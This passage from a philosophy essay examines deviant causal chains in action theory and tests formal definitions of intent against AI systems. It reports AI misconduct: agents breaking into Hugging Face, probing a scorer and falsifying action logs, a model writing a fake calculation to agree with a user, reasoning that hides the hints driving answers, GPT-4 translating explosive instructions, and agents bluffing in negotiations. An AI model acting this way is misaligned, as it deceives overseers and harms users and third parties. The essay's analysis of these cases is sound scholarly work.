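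Steward (2012), in *Actions as Processes*, argues that actions are processes. In one of her examples, Jones is buttering his toast angrily. Steward thinks we are describing a process, which can be angry now and calm later, and which could have lasted longer than it did. We aren't calling the whole event angry, because if Jones calms down after a few strokes, the buttering as a whole may turn out to have been calm. Nor do we have an exact slice of the event in mind. On her view, an event cannot change from angry to calm, but can only have some parts that are angry and others that are calm.

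Stout agrees with Hornsby that a process can be under way and unfinished but, unlike her, he treats it as a particular that persists. This disagreement probably matters less for the problem of deviance than what her account adds to his. She explains how an agent can be bringing about a result throughout an action, without an earlier event inside the agent having to bring it about first. Stout's claim that a result belongs to the working of a mechanism also provides something that Hornsby's categories lack.

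Treating actions as processes rather than events does not exclude the climber. "His hold is loosening" also describes something under way. It can speed up, it could have stopped halfway, and it can be true even if his hands never open completely. Melting snow and spreading blushes are processes in the same sense, and neither is something anyone does. Hornsby considers a gust of wind that lifts someone's arm, and says only that events of fundamentally different sorts can fit the description "her arm's going up". That is surely right, but it does not explain why the climber's loosening grip belongs with the arm lifted by the wind. Saying that he was not engaged in the activity of letting go only restates what needs to be explained.

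Hornsby could object to the question, since she agrees with Anscombe that it is hopeless to look for the conditions an event must satisfy to be an action. If there are no such conditions, the climber can't be a counterexample to them. Her position is consistent, but while it removes the demand for a definition, it doesn't explain why the climber's letting go wasn't intentional. Stout at least tries to explain this by saying that the climber's nerves would have weakened his hands whatever he needed to do with them.

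Secondary deviance also remains a problem after the change of category. Suppose the woman is halfway across the street when a van hits her and throws her onto the far pavement. She was crossing the street intentionally, and she got to the other side, but she didn't get there by crossing. Hornsby says that a directed activity yields a finished action when it reaches its completion, so she would have to say that the van cut the crossing short rather than completing it, and nobody would disagree. In the gunman's case it is less obvious what completes the activity, and Stout faces the same difficulty in saying which results belong to a process.

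### Bianchi's defence of events

Bianchi (2024), in *Challenging the Process View of Action*, thinks Steward and Stout have gone too far. He defends a pluralist view, on which activities such as climbing are processes, but acts with a built-in end are events. His main example is Anne Lorimor, who in 2019, aged 89, became the oldest person to climb Kilimanjaro to its highest summit. He counts her climbing as a process, but her climbing of Kilimanjaro to its summit as an event that did not exist until she got there. This is close to Hornsby's position, and Bianchi suggests she may be a pluralist too.

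Bianchi's main argument concerns achievements, such as winning a race or reaching a summit. It may take someone 27 hours to reach the top, but she is not reaching it throughout those 27 hours. Similarly, a man who finds his left sock and, some time later, the right one has found the pair, but he was not finding the pair in between. Because these actions do not go on through time as processes do, Bianchi concludes that some actions are not processes. He adds that people can vote at a meeting by not raising their hands, if a convention counts that as a vote, and that this need not involve any process of voting.

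One could reply that reaching the summit is only the point at which a process of climbing ends. Bianchi answers that reaching it is still something the climber did, and that it would be odd to leave it off a list of her actions. This seems right, but it is a problem only for someone who says that every action is a process. Hornsby already holds that achievements depend on activity without being made of it. Stout accepts that a man can get a ball of paper into a bin even though there is no moment at which he is getting it in.

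Bianchi also answers Steward's example of angry buttering. If Lorimor's ascent was laborious at first and steady later, her climbing changed, but we need not say that the completed act of climbing to the summit changed too. Steward's example therefore supports the claim that activities are processes, which Bianchi accepts, but leaves open whether acts are processes.

The argument from unfinished actions is more troublesome. Ben Wolfson points out that if the fire brigade saves a house, nobody concludes that it was not burning down. Similarly, if a falling rock had killed Lorimor halfway, it would still be true that she was climbing to the summit. Bianchi agrees, but says that this sentence can describe her activity rather than the act she never completed. He thinks we could replace it with "she will climb to the summit if nothing stops her". In his view, the fact that she is climbing supports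 that prediction, together with facts such as her direction, her abilities and her intention to reach the top.

But this again divides the action into an activity, an intention and some favourable circumstances, which can all be present without the right connection. Suppose Lorimor is climbing Kilimanjaro to fetch gloves she left in a higher hut. She will then come back down to sleep before setting out for the summit in the morning. She is climbing towards the summit, she is able to reach it and intends to, and she will if nothing stops her. Yet she isn't climbing to the summit now, because she isn't climbing *in order to* reach it. Bianchi uses the phrase "in order to" about a person who breaks eggs and says that he is baking a cake. It names the connection that causal theorists, Anscombeans and Stout all try to explain.

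The same problem affects his treatment of practical knowledge. David Charles argues that Lorimor knows, as she climbs, that she is climbing Kilimanjaro to its summit, although she can't know that she will arrive. So what she knows about can't be an event that includes her arrival. Bianchi replies that she needs to know without observation only that she is climbing and what she intends. If he is right, formal causation also has a problem, because the thought that was supposed to unite the whole ascent now covers an activity and a separate intention. But Lorimor knows both of these things on her way to fetch her gloves, when she would not say she was on her way to the summit. When she does set out for the summit, she also seems to know what she is climbing for.

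If Bianchi is right that acts are events, a killing is an event that ends with a death. The gunman fired at his victim, and the pigs trampled the victim to death. Treating the gunman's act as an event rather than a process makes it no easier to say whether that death was the end of what he was doing.

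## Definitions of intent for AI systems and whether they exclude deviant cases

Computer scientists and lawyers have begun to define intent for AI systems. They want definitions that someone can apply by calculation or experiment, without first deciding whether the system acted intentionally, so deviant cases test these definitions just as they test the causal theory. Whether a system intended a harm or caused it by accident could also affect liability. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) considers it plausible that makers of agents should be held to a higher standard when the agents cause harm intentionally than when they cause it negligently or by pure accident.

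### Guaranteeing the outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) informally define an agent as having intended to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would have made the other action just as good for the agent. For example, Alice waters her plants but would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow.

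In the main example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him, and the effort and risk of starting the fire reduce that by 10. Burning the garage is then worth 90, and staying at home is worth 0. If we guarantee him the payout, staying at home is worth 100, which is at least as good as 90, so he intends to get the payout. If we guarantee only that Alice will lose her car, staying at home is still worth 0, so he does not intend to destroy the car. He does intend the fire, because a guaranteed fire would bring him the payout. In the same way, a robot that resists attempts to switch it off before it has fetched the coffee intends to stay on.

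To make this precise, Ward and colleagues use structural causal influence models. Such a model is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. The variables are the agent's decision, chance variables such as the fire and the payout, and utilities, which measure how good the result is for the agent. Each variable except the decision has a function that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it and some random background factors. A *setting* assigns a value to every background factor, and each setting has a probability. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's decision for whatever it observes. The setting and the policy together determine the value of every variable. The model can represent the world either as it is or as the agent believes it to be, and the main definition uses the agent's beliefs.

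In slightly simplified form, an agent with policy π intentionally causes an outcome O in setting *e* if and only if there are a set of outcomes Y that includes O, a set of settings W that includes *e*, and an alternative policy π′ such that:

1. expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when, in the settings W, we fix the outcomes Y as they would be under π; and
2. no smaller choice of Y or W satisfies the first condition.

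Y may need to include several outcomes because people often act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and no single reason would be enough to make her give. The second condition excludes side effects, such as receiving the charity's newsletter. W is meant to exclude coincidences. For example, a spy sends signals to lure submarines into minefields. If a signal fails to arrive and the submarine happens to choose the minefield anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever the spy did.

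The basic idea comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), who define what it is to intend to affect a variable, such as whether a patient lives, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. A surgeon who intends to affect this does not intend both possible outcomes, so they also define what it is to intend a particular outcome. As Ward and colleagues restate this definition, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to affect the variable, the outcome is possible, and no other possible outcome is better for the agent.

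Ward and colleagues object to the older definition with the example of an algorithm that recommends videos and is rewarded for the time people spend watching. It can keep a user watching by showing addictive videos. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the algorithm an even higher reward, although it cannot make anyone fall asleep. On the older definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep, because that is the best outcome. On the new definition, it intends this only when its videos keep the user watching, because fixing the outcome makes a difference in that case but not when the user would have fallen asleep anyway.

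Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model. Halpern's notion of an actual cause refines the but-for test. Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, but if she hadn't thrown it, Billy would have thrown his and shattered the bottle. Her throw is still an actual cause because, if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, the bottle would have survived without her throw. This refinement handles backup causes like Billy, but it does not distinguish normal routes from deviant ones.

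### The neighbour's lamp

The following variant of the garage case does not appear in the paper. Bob strikes a match to burn down his garage, but the match goes out. Its flare startles a neighbour, who drops her lamp, and the lamp burns the garage down. Bob is in much the same position as the gunman whose shot stampeded the pigs. He did not burn the garage down intentionally, even though he struck the match intentionally, he wanted the garage to burn, and it would not have burned if he hadn't struck the match.

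The informal definition does not distinguish this fire from the one Bob planned, because he would have stayed at home if the fire had been guaranteed, however it was going to start. The formal definition concerns what an agent causes in a particular setting, so it might distinguish the two, depending on what Bob's own model contains.

Suppose first that Bob's model includes the match but not the neighbour. In this model, a match that goes out burns nothing. The match did go out, so in that setting the model contains no fire for his decision to cause, and by the theorem he did not intentionally cause the fire. This verdict is right, and it depends on Bob's ignorance. Ward and colleagues treat Chisholm's nephew, whom they call Louis, similarly. Louis does not realise that the pedestrian he runs over is his uncle, so he does not intentionally kill his uncle.

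But Bob's model might be simpler, containing only the striking of the match, the fire that usually follows, and the payout. It would not distinguish a fire started by the match from one started by a lamp. In the setting where he strikes the match and the garage burns, his decision is an actual cause of the fire, and guaranteeing the fire would have made staying at home just as good, so by the definition he intentionally caused it. The theorem does not prevent this result, because it gives only a necessary condition, which Bob meets. It is also unclear which of the two models is his, since plans leave most details open, and few people who strike a match have settled how many steps they expect between the flame and the fire.

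Alternatively, Bob may know that his neighbour sometimes walks past with a lamp and that a flare could startle her, though he isn't counting on it. People might disagree about whether the fire would then be an accident. But the answer shouldn't depend on how much trouble it was to strike the match, and under the formal definition it does. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 90% chance that the match will burn the garage, a 5% chance that it will go out and the lamp will burn the garage instead, and a 5% chance that there will be no fire. The payout is again worth 100.

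| Cost of striking the match | Value of striking it | Value of staying at home if we guarantee only the fires the match would have started | Does Bob intentionally cause the lamp fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 − 10 = 85 | 90 | No |
| 2 | 95 − 2 = 93 | 90 | Yes |

When striking the match lowers utility by 10, guaranteeing the fires that the match would have started is enough to keep Bob at home, so the smallest sufficient set of settings leaves out the lamp. When striking it lowers utility by 2, this guarantee is not quite enough, and the set must include the lamp.

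The same arithmetic can exclude an ordinary success. Suppose the 90% consists of an 87% chance that the night is dry and the match burns the garage, and a 3% chance that the night is damp and the match still burns it. At a cost of 10, staying at home is worth 87 if the dry-night fires are guaranteed, which is more than 85. The definition therefore implies that on a damp night Bob does not intentionally cause the fire, even though his match starts it as he planned.

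A simpler condition would count every setting in which the alternative policy would have led to a different outcome. It would still handle the spy case and would again include the damp night. But it would also include the lamp fire, whatever the penalty for striking the match, because there would have been no fire without the flare.

Ward and colleagues could reply that they never meant to exclude the lamp case. They formalise the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they state is distinct from intentional action. Bob struck the match with the intention of burning down his garage, regardless of what happened afterwards. This is a good defence of the informal definition but a weaker one of the formal definition, which they present as a definition of what an agent "intentionally causes" in a setting.

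The definition can also give the wrong result when Louis has no false belief about who the pedestrian is. Suppose he recognises his uncle in the road and decides to run him down, and the decision unnerves him so badly that his hands jerk the wheel and the car hits and kills his uncle. If his model contains only the decision and the death, the definition implies that he intentionally caused the death, although the jerk of his hands was not an action.

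### A climber with no alternatives

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define an agent as having intended an action if she performed it, she had at least two possible actions to choose from, and none of the others had a higher expected utility for her. They use the second condition to exclude Davidson's climber, arguing that he had no alternative by the time he let go, so he did not intend to let go. They add that if he had stayed calm, he might have let go intentionally at the same moment.

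This fits Adams's remark that the man with the vase would have dropped it even if he had changed his mind once he was shaking. But the definition takes the set of possible actions as given. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that whether someone intends what he does at gunpoint depends on how we model that set, and the same is true of the climber. We leave "hold on" out of his options only because we already know that nervousness made him let go.

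The condition also excludes some intentional actions. In Frankfurt's version of Tom and Ann, Tom looks at his watch intentionally, even though in one clear sense he has no alternative, because Ann is ready to step in. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set aside the free will debate in which such cases arise.

### Trying the definition on trained systems

It is hard to find out what a trained system believes, so Ward and colleagues also define intent by behaviour. Observers fix an outcome in the system's actual environment and see whether the system's behaviour changes. If it does, and the outcome belongs to a smallest set of outcomes with this effect, the system counts as having intended the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the first for any agent that would make the best choice under any intervention and would depart from its alternative policy only when it gains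 by doing so.

Ward and colleagues apply their definition of intent to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to collect a coin. In the original levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, and an agent trained on them learned to run to the end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its running, although running had reliably brought it to the coin in the original levels. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course for the coin, and they conclude that this agent intended to get the coin.

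The test thus detects one kind of accident, in which a system regularly produces a good result without aiming at it. Bob's fire is a different kind, because he was aiming at exactly that result and would have behaved differently if we had guaranteed it.

Ward and colleagues also applied the test to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 by adding sentences to its prompts. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a heart attack, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues count this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help.

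In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this change implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name may have led it to put harmlessness before helpfulness. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4. Until testers can fix an outcome without changing anything else, a changed answer is weak evidence even of what a language model intends.

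### Ashton's foreseeable causation

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law. His definition of direct intent does not require any particular kind of model or a numerical measure of utility. An agent directly intends a result by performing an action if:

1. it could have acted differently;
2. it can observe or infer the result;
3. by its own estimate, the action can foreseeably cause the result; and
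4. it aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause the result.

Bob meets all four conditions when he strikes the match. This is the correct result, because at that moment he intends to burn down the garage. Ashton holds that intent must not depend on success, so he would say Bob had this intent even if the match had gone out and nothing else had happened.

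Ashton gives a second version of the definition for looking back on what an agent did. Its third condition is that the action "foreseeably caused" the result, by the agent's estimate at the time. This could require the agent to foresee only that the action would cause the result, or also how it would. Bob foresaw that striking the match would cause a fire but not how, so he meets the condition only on the first reading.

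Ashton's explanation favours the first reading. He wants to exclude "accidental or freakish results", meaning results the agent could not have predicted from the action. A fire is a very predictable result of striking a match to start one. Bob could not have predicted the route by which the fire started, but a freakish route can lead to a foreseeable result, as in Bernstein's example of the heart attack. The lamp fire therefore counts as directly intended.

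Requiring the agent to foresee the route would exclude the lamp case, but Ashton would then have to say how detailed that foresight must be. He cannot exclude the case merely because it is unlikely, since he insists that an assassin who fires from a great distance, knowing that he will probably miss, directly intends the death if he hits. Otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity.

Lawyers also treat a causal chain as broken when someone else's voluntary act came between the defendant's act and the harm. Ashton leaves out such intervening acts because they are difficult to represent in a causal framework. Including them would not help with Bob's case, because the neighbour drops her lamp when she is startled, which is no more voluntary than the loosening of the climber's grip. It would help if she had seen Bob's match fail and thrown the lamp at the garage out of spite.

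Ashton reviews an older definition of intention, which Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque stated in a formal logic in 1990, building on Bratman's work. It has a clause meant to exclude accidental success. As Ashton describes it, an agent that intends to reach a state must have at least an initial plan for reaching it, and what actually happens along the way must not be something outside its goals. This seems to exclude the lamp case, because Bob did not have the goal of startling anyone. But the definition is a form of plan matching, so we would again have to decide which unplanned events matter. For example, Bob did not have the goal of scorching his thumb either, even though a scorched thumb would not make the fire an accident.

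Ashton's account differs more clearly from Ward's over Alice's car. Ashton also defines oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent thinks are almost certain to follow from its action or from the result it directly intends. Under this definition, Bob obliquely intends to destroy the car if he is almost certain that the fire will destroy it. Ward and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects from their definition of intent.

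### Intent as a score or a legal attribution

Some more recent work measures intent, or attributes it, by how a system functions. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a score for how far a system behaves like an intentional agent. Evaluators would rate it from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- purpose, or keeping to a stable objective;
- foresight, or anticipating consequences;
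- volition, or starting things without a prompt;
- temporal commitment, or sticking to a plan through interruptions;
- coherence, or fitting means to ends consistently.

The average of the five ratings places the system on one of five levels, from 0 to 4. An average of 3.0 puts it on level 3, and 3.6 puts it on level 4. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a system that drafts and revises contracts and scores about 3.0. At that level, they suggest safeguards such as having a lawyer approve key clauses. They call the score a proposal, not a validated benchmark, and warn that systems might simulate intentional behaviour during an evaluation.

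The score rates the system as a whole, so it is the same for everything the system does. Suppose the drafting system inserts a ruinous clause to win a concession, and later inserts the same clause because a damaged file has scrambled its notes. The system is at level 3 in both cases. The score may still help us decide how closely to supervise the system, but we cannot use it to determine whether either insertion was intentional.

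*Operational Agency* (2026) similarly uses a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for a guilty mind. If developers explicitly designed a system's reward function to get around copyright protections, that would be direct evidence of a specific intent to infringe. The reward function is reasonable evidence of what the system is for, but the system could also infringe a copyright through a fault unrelated to its reward, and the proxy would not distinguish that infringement from one that came from pursuing the reward.

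In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has never simply described someone's inner states, since courts infer it from conduct and impute it to corporations, which have no minds. They think the law should likewise treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes, while the people and firms that deploy the system remain responsible. They would consider factors including the system's autonomy, persistence and opacity, where it operates, and whether its design induces people to rely on it.

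They support the first two factors with two experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a web server despite missing software, permission errors, port conflicts and a corrupted configuration. It did not always succeed, but in 50 trials it never switched to a different goal and almost never just repeated a failed command. In the other, pairs of agents held 100 negotiations over a software licence, and some bluffed about budget limits that nobody had given them. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, designed and ran both experiments and initially evaluated the results with little human steering, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat them.

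Gervais and Nay regard persistence through obstacles as a sign of purpose rather than accident. Persistence is a sign of what an agent wants, but the agent can still get it by accident. If Bob reaches for a second match when the first goes out, he shows that he wants the fire, yet if the lamp starts it before he can strike again, the fire is still an accident.

They consider harm that comes about in unexpected ways, mainly to explain why the law can often disregard how it came about. Someone who deploys a system while consciously ignoring a substantial risk may be reckless even if he did not foresee how the harm would occur. This seems right, because recklessness requires awareness of a risk but not a plan. When nobody can reconstruct how a human decision led to a harmful output, they think courts may draw adverse inferences against the firm that controlled the system, or require less proof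 of the connection between its design choices and the harm. This may be a fair way to assign liability when the facts are unknown. It also means that a court could find against the firm without learning whether the harm was more like a fire from Bob's match or one from his neighbour's lamp.

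## Whether an AI system's output belongs to a process of acting

The fire from Bob's match and the fire from his neighbour's lamp differ in how they come about, which is what Stout's process account is meant to explain. To apply his formula to an AI system's output, such as a sentence or the deletion of a file, we can ask four questions:

1. Is there a mechanism at work that characteristically produces what some goal requires?
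2. Would it have produced something else if the situation had changed and the goal had required something else?
3. Is this output part of that mechanism's working, or did something else produce it while the mechanism was running?
4. Is the mechanism the system's own, or does it belong to the user, the developer or the surrounding software?

The first two questions overlap, but a fixed routine can do well on one and badly on the other. A script that deletes the oldest files every night reliably keeps a disk from filling up, but it would still delete them after someone doubled the storage, when nothing needed deleting.

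A causal theorist would start by looking for an intention inside the system, a state that represents the deletion of the file and is directed at bringing it about. She would then ask whether that state caused the deletion in the right way. Finding such a state is difficult. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have inner states that represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs, desires and intentions require. Even if the theorist found an intention, it might have caused the deletion by accident. Stout's formula lets us start instead by changing the situation and watching what the system does, although we may have to look inside the system when two mechanisms would produce the same output.

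Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, draws a related contrast between "deep" and "shallow" theories of belief and desire. On deep theories, beliefs and desires are inner states, and intentional actions are the behaviour that these states cause in the right way. On shallow theories, to have a belief or desire is to be disposed to respond appropriately in a wide range of situations, and intentional actions are the responses that manifest this pattern. A shallow theorist doesn't need the phrase "in the right way", but she has to explain when a response manifests a pattern rather than merely fits it. Stout has the same difficulty explaining when a result belongs to a process.

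### Two ways to delete a file

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to upgrade a program to a new version and to leave all files ending in ".old" alone until a backup has finished. The agent writes a detailed plan. The last step is to delete settings.old, because the new version would otherwise load the wrong settings.

In the first case, the agent works through the plan, checks that the backup has finished, and deletes the file at the last step. In the second case, the plan is so long that the software drops the oldest text to make room, and the user's request about the backup is lost. A language model can use only the text it receives at each step, called its context. As Frankish explains, a chatbot's software stores the conversation up to a certain limit and feeds it back to the model with every new input. At step three, the agent tidies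 up, as it does in every project unless someone has asked it not to, and deletes settings.old along with some other leftovers.

In both cases the agent had a plan to delete the file, the plan caused the deletion, and the file is gone. If the plan had been shorter in the second case, the request would have stayed in the context and the file would have survived the tidying. The simple causal theory therefore cannot tell the two deletions apart. We can tell them apart by changing the situation:

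| Change to the situation | Planned deletion at the last step | Early deletion at step three |
|---|---|---|
| The new version ignores settings.old | The agent leaves the file alone | The agent deletes the file anyway |
| The troublesome file is called settings.bak | The agent deletes settings.bak | The tidying leaves settings.bak alone |
| The backup fails | The agent keeps the file or asks the user what to do | The agent deletes the file anyway |
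| The user repeats his request before step three | The agent deletes the file at the last step, as before | The file survives the tidying |

The planned deletion depends on what the move to the new version requires, but the early deletion does not. If we replaced the plan with a soup recipe of the same length, the recipe would also push the user's request out of the context, and the agent would still delete the file at step three, although nobody had planned to delete it.

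The early deletion is closer to the reckless nephew's driving than to the climber's loosening grip. Tidying up is something the agent does, and its tidying responds to which files look like leftovers. The nephew's driving belonged to a mechanism for getting somewhere, not to one for killing his uncle. Similarly, the agent deleted settings.old in order to tidy up, not to make the new version work. It also did not intentionally disobey the user. Someone who throws away papers on purpose, having forgotten he was asked to keep them, doesn't intentionally go against the request either.

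In a harder case that combines the two, the agent deletes settings.old at step three partly because it looks like a leftover and partly because the plan calls for deleting it later. Running the task again with small changes would show that the agent can delete the file for either reason, but not which reason led it to do so the first time. Schroeder's purchase of a bicycle raised the same problem. We can investigate a language model further than we can Schroeder, because a developer who has saved the original run can often repeat it exactly and then interfere with one part of the model's internal activity at a time. Whether this settles the matter depends on whether anyone can identify the parts that correspond to tidying and to the plan.

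### Planning and stated reasoning

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a mechanism that works towards a later result in a language model, even though such models produce text one word or word fragment at a time. They examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had produced any of the second line, they found activity corresponding to the words "rabbit" and "habit", and the line then ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they added activity for "green", it ended in "green". They repeated such interventions on 25 poems, and the line ended in the chosen word about 70% of the time.

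The earlier words in the line also changed, so that they led up to the new ending. This is good evidence of a mechanism that fits means to an end, at least over the length of a line. But the experimenters changed the planned word, whereas Stout's formula concerns changes in circumstances while the goal stays the same. A line of verse is also much shorter than the task of moving a program to a new version.

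A simpler experiment, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, shows how different mechanisms can produce the same answer. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. Early in training, the network answered every problem in its training set correctly but did badly on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. After 10,000 passes through the training data, it did well on both, having developed a general method. The early and late networks give the same answer to a problem from the training set, but the early one would have given whatever answer the training set contained, correct or not, while the late one uses a method that also works for other numbers.

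Many current systems write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning doesn't always show which process the answer belongs to. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for a result that depended on the cosine of a large number, which it could not compute, and told it that the user had worked out the result by hand and got 4. The model wrote a calculation that ended in 4. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to find an intermediate figure that would produce it. The answer therefore belonged to a process of agreeing with the user, even though the written steps looked like part of a calculation.

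In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The switch shows that this change in the situation affected the answer, but in most cases nobody could have learned this from the written reasoning.

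Mismatches seem to be rarer without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers counted a pair as evidence of rationalisation if the model did this systematically, which happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. This is compatible with the results from planted hints, because a model can be consistent and still fail to mention what influenced it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for their successors.

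In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and investigators had to work out what the agents wanted. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to get the answers to their tasks. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and they believed that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer as well as whether it was right. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents' behaviour made sense given a false assumption,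 like that of the man who throws salt over his shoulder. Their reasoning is stronger evidence because they apparently had no interest in disguising it, but they did show a strong interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions, mostly small tests. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on an AI model that had taken part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing.

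### Whether language models have goals

An output belongs to a process of acting only if the process serves a goal. Frankish thinks chatbots have a great many beliefs but only one desire. He asked ChatGPT where Balzac married, where Balzac's bride was that day, and which town a fan of Balzac should visit to see where he had married. ChatGPT's answers were all consistent with a wedding in Berdychiv, Ukraine. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these answers without crediting ChatGPT with the belief that Balzac married there.

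Frankish doesn't think the same method supports crediting a language model with a desire to inform anyone. When we use the method to predict behaviour, we assume that a system has the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and a language model has no needs that informing or comforting people would meet. A chess computer has no needs either, but we can treat it as wanting to play chess. Frankish suggests that a language model likewise wants only to play what he calls the chat game. The game has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and has to reply cooperatively by the standards of human conversation. On this view, a chatbot that produces the sentence "That mushroom is poisonous" is making a move in the game, not warning anybody.

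Frankish considers the objection that we could interpret people in the same way. He replies that a person's speech is part of a vast web of other behaviour, and that we have to attribute many more desires to people to make sense of the whole web. This is a good reply for people, but it also counts against extending his conclusion from chatbots to coding agents. To predict that a coding agent will rewrite a function when a test fails, or look for a missing file in another folder, we have to suppose that it is trying to get the program to work.

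He could answer that a coding agent's commands are also text, and that a cooperative reply to the user requires a working program. He does allow for further desires that serve the desire to play. But in answering this way he would concede all that Stout's formula needs. Someone who posts a letter only to please his mother still posts it intentionally. Similarly, if an agent migrates a program to a new version only as a move in the chat game, a mechanism can still produce what the migration requires.

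Goldstein and Levinstein cite coding agents as striking new evidence that language models may have dispositions to act. These agents break a large task into smaller ones, write and correct code across many files, run tests, and try again when a plan fails. They often write a list of steps and then follow it. Earlier evidence came from experiments with games. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues (2024) had models play the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide some money and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously been the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers did not change, but it asked for less as a responder if it had previously been the proposer.

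The games are weaker evidence than the coding. A model that offers more after playing the other role may be taking account of what the other player will accept, or it may just be repeating figures from earlier in the conversation. To distinguish the two, we would need to change the game so that a more generous offer no longer helped and see whether the offers fell. A coding agent's task often includes such changes, since a test can fail for many reasons and each reason requires a different repair.

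Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. A user's prompt sets a coding agent's goals, and each session starts with no memory of the last. The agent's behaviour reflects its training and the instructions of both its developer and its user, so its goals may be a patchwork. They think instability may be the most serious problem. If small changes in the wording of a request lead to very different behaviour, it is hard to see the agent as using various means to pursue a single goal.

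They suggest two possible replies. One is that each session produces a different agent, so that one may want to win at chess and the next to write a poem. This fits the process account well, because a mechanism needs to last only as long as the activity. A person with severe amnesia can make an omelette on purpose even if she had no interest in omelettes an hour earlier and won't remember making it an hour later. Instability matters more when it occurs within a task. If a differently worded error message would have led the agent to abandon the move to the new version, we have less reason to think that moving the program was what it was doing.

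The other reply is that the model has a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its outputs differ because they don't express what it believes. But almost any output fits this goal, so attributing it to the model is informative only where pleasing the user and doing the task well require different outputs. The cosine problem was such a case, since agreeing with the user affected the result more than calculating did. We could also check whether a coding agent would report a failed test when the user plainly hoped it had passed.

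### Sampling and choice

A language model assigns a probability to every word or fragment that could come next, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore lead to different outputs. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that this variation is not choice, because a system that chooses must evaluate alternatives and commit itself to one. He argues that nothing in a language model endorses or disowns an output, and that randomness does not make anyone the author of what happens.

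His main conclusion is that language models are not morally responsible for anything. He holds that responsibility requires an agent who can make commitments. Making commitments requires states that are meaningful to the agent herself and the ability to regard her actions as her own, and he thinks language models have neither. He compares them to a thermometer that displays 22°C. The display is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the figure is wrong, the thermometer is broken rather than mistaken.

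Randomness need not prevent a system from acting. Suppose we run the coding agent's task 100 times. Because of random choices, the agent uses different commands and takes the steps in different orders, but in 96 of the runs settings.old is gone by the end and the new version works. The random choices affect how the agent reaches that result, much as small tremors affect the path of a hand that still reaches the cup. We can explain the result by what the task required, whichever words the software picked.

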